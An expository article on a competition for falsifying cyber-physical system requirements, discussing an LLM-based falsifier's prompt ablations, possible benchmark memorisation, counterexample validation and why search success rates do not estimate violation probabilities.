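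### Signal names, physics and memory

To find out which parts of the prompt help the language model, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues added them one after another. They used a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, with low reasoning effort. The table again shows the number of successful trials out of ten and the average number of simulations.

| Requirement | Ranges and scores only | Plus names and formula | Plus outputs | Plus critical time |
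|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| AT6b | 5 (60.2) | 9 (50.7) | 10 (14.2) | 10 (9.3) |
| CC1: gap between the last two cars stays at or below 40 | 10 (11.4) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.1) | 10 (1.0) |
| CC5 | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |
| NNx | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |
| NN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The names and the formula account for nearly all of the gain on AT1. For AT6b, where the car has to be fast while the engine turns slowly, the recorded outputs help more. On CC5 the added information made the search worse. A model may keep testing inputs that fit an assumed cause and effect, although the paper does not examine this case.

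Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the large gains on the car to the close match between names such as "throttle" and "speed" and their physical meaning. They also looked at the written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, an open model, on AT1, which began "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed." They caution that this is not direct evidence about GPT-5 mini, whose full reasoning they could not see.

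Another explanation is that the models already knew the benchmarks. The car model has been public since 2015, and the competition's reports include every formula. They also describe useful inputs in words, because ATheNA's developers have to disclose their scoring functions. For AT1, the published advice is a high throttle for the first 17 s and little braking. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, and their experiment cannot rule it out, because it adds the names and the formula to the prompt together. Either could help the model reason about a car or recognise a known test.

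Some results are evidence against simple recall. LLM-Falsifier never violated AT51, even though the published advice for it gives three exact throttle settings. It also never violated SC or the magnet's requirement with β = 0.04, although other tools had violated both. Violating AT1 does not require memory of the benchmark, since anyone who knows what a throttle does could guess the answer.

With the shortest prompt, the model's first input violated NNx in all ten trials. The prompt omitted names and the formula, and no scores were available yet, so the model knew only that each value had to lie between 1.95 and 2.05. Neither physics nor memory of the requirement can explain this result. The model probably begins with a simple pattern, such as the same value at every control point, that happens to violate NNx and that random sampling almost never produces. A fair comparison should therefore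 include a baseline that tries constant inputs and corners first.

Replacing "throttle" with a neutral label in both the prompt and the formula would show how much the names contribute to GLLMPro's results. Changing the constants in the model, or using an unpublished system, would test whether GLLMPro relies on memory of published benchmarks. The competition has five synthetic models whose signals have no physical meaning, but GLLMPro has no submitted results for them. An engineer with a new system would benefit from general knowledge of throttles and brakes, but not from knowledge of old benchmarks.

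### Checking counterexamples by running them again

A counterexample is convincing if someone else can reproduce it, however the search found it. When Khandait and colleagues re-run the submitted inputs, they check that each input stays within the permitted ranges, that the verdict is correct, and that the reported robustness agrees with that verdict. They stress that the check is there to catch technical and human errors and that they do not suspect cheating.

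Some of the errors that validation caught were trivial. For example, the fuel-control requirement AFC27 only allows throttle values below 61.2. ARIsTEO used values just under this limit, but the file format rounded them to exactly 61.2, so the validator rejected the inputs. This case and FalCAuN's unconfirmed violations show that a result can fail validation because of the input, the file or the monitor.

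The magnet is a more serious case, because in both years the validator did not confirm some of the violations that ARIsTEO and ATheNA reported. In 2025 the organisers inspected the disputed inputs by hand and found them correct. The validator's developer had left the competition, and nobody had time to find the fault. The 2026 magnet results for these two tools are still unconfirmed, while the validator confirmed all the violations that ForeSee, GLLMPro and the Bayesian search reported. The validator does not yet support the synthetic models.

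A confirmed counterexample shows only that the simulated system violates the specification. The engineer still has to decide whether the input could occur in use and whether the real system would respond in the same way.

### Why a search does not give a probability

The share of a search's simulations that end in violations depends on how the search chooses inputs, so it may be high even when the system rarely fails. On AT1 in the fixed format, GLLMPro ran ten simulations across its ten trials, and all ten were violations. Uniform random sampling ran 15,000 simulations and found none, so with 95% confidence, less than about 0.02% of the car's possible inputs cause a violation.

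The competition's success rates can be misread in the same way. "Ten out of ten" means the tool found at least one violation in each trial, whether this took one simulation or 1,400. Estimating the probability of a violation requires fresh inputs drawn from the distribution expected in use, although the counterexamples can show which conditions are worth estimating separately.

A failed search is even harder to interpret. In 2026, no tool found a violation of the steam condenser's requirement. In the free format, five searches ran ten times each, and Part-X gave an upper bound of zero for the violating share. A year earlier, FReaK had found a violation of the same requirement in all ten of its trials, after 45 simulations on average, and the validator had confirmed every one. The model and the formula had not changed, but FReaK did not take part in 2026.

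The results do not show why the five searches failed. The searches' control points may have excluded the inputs that cause a violation, or the score may have led them away from those inputs. Running more simulations does not help in either case, since a search can run any number of them in the wrong region.

If a random search finds no violation in 1,500 simulations, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.2% of the inputs violate the requirement. The competition did not run this baseline on the condenser, so its 2026 results give no such limit for that controller.
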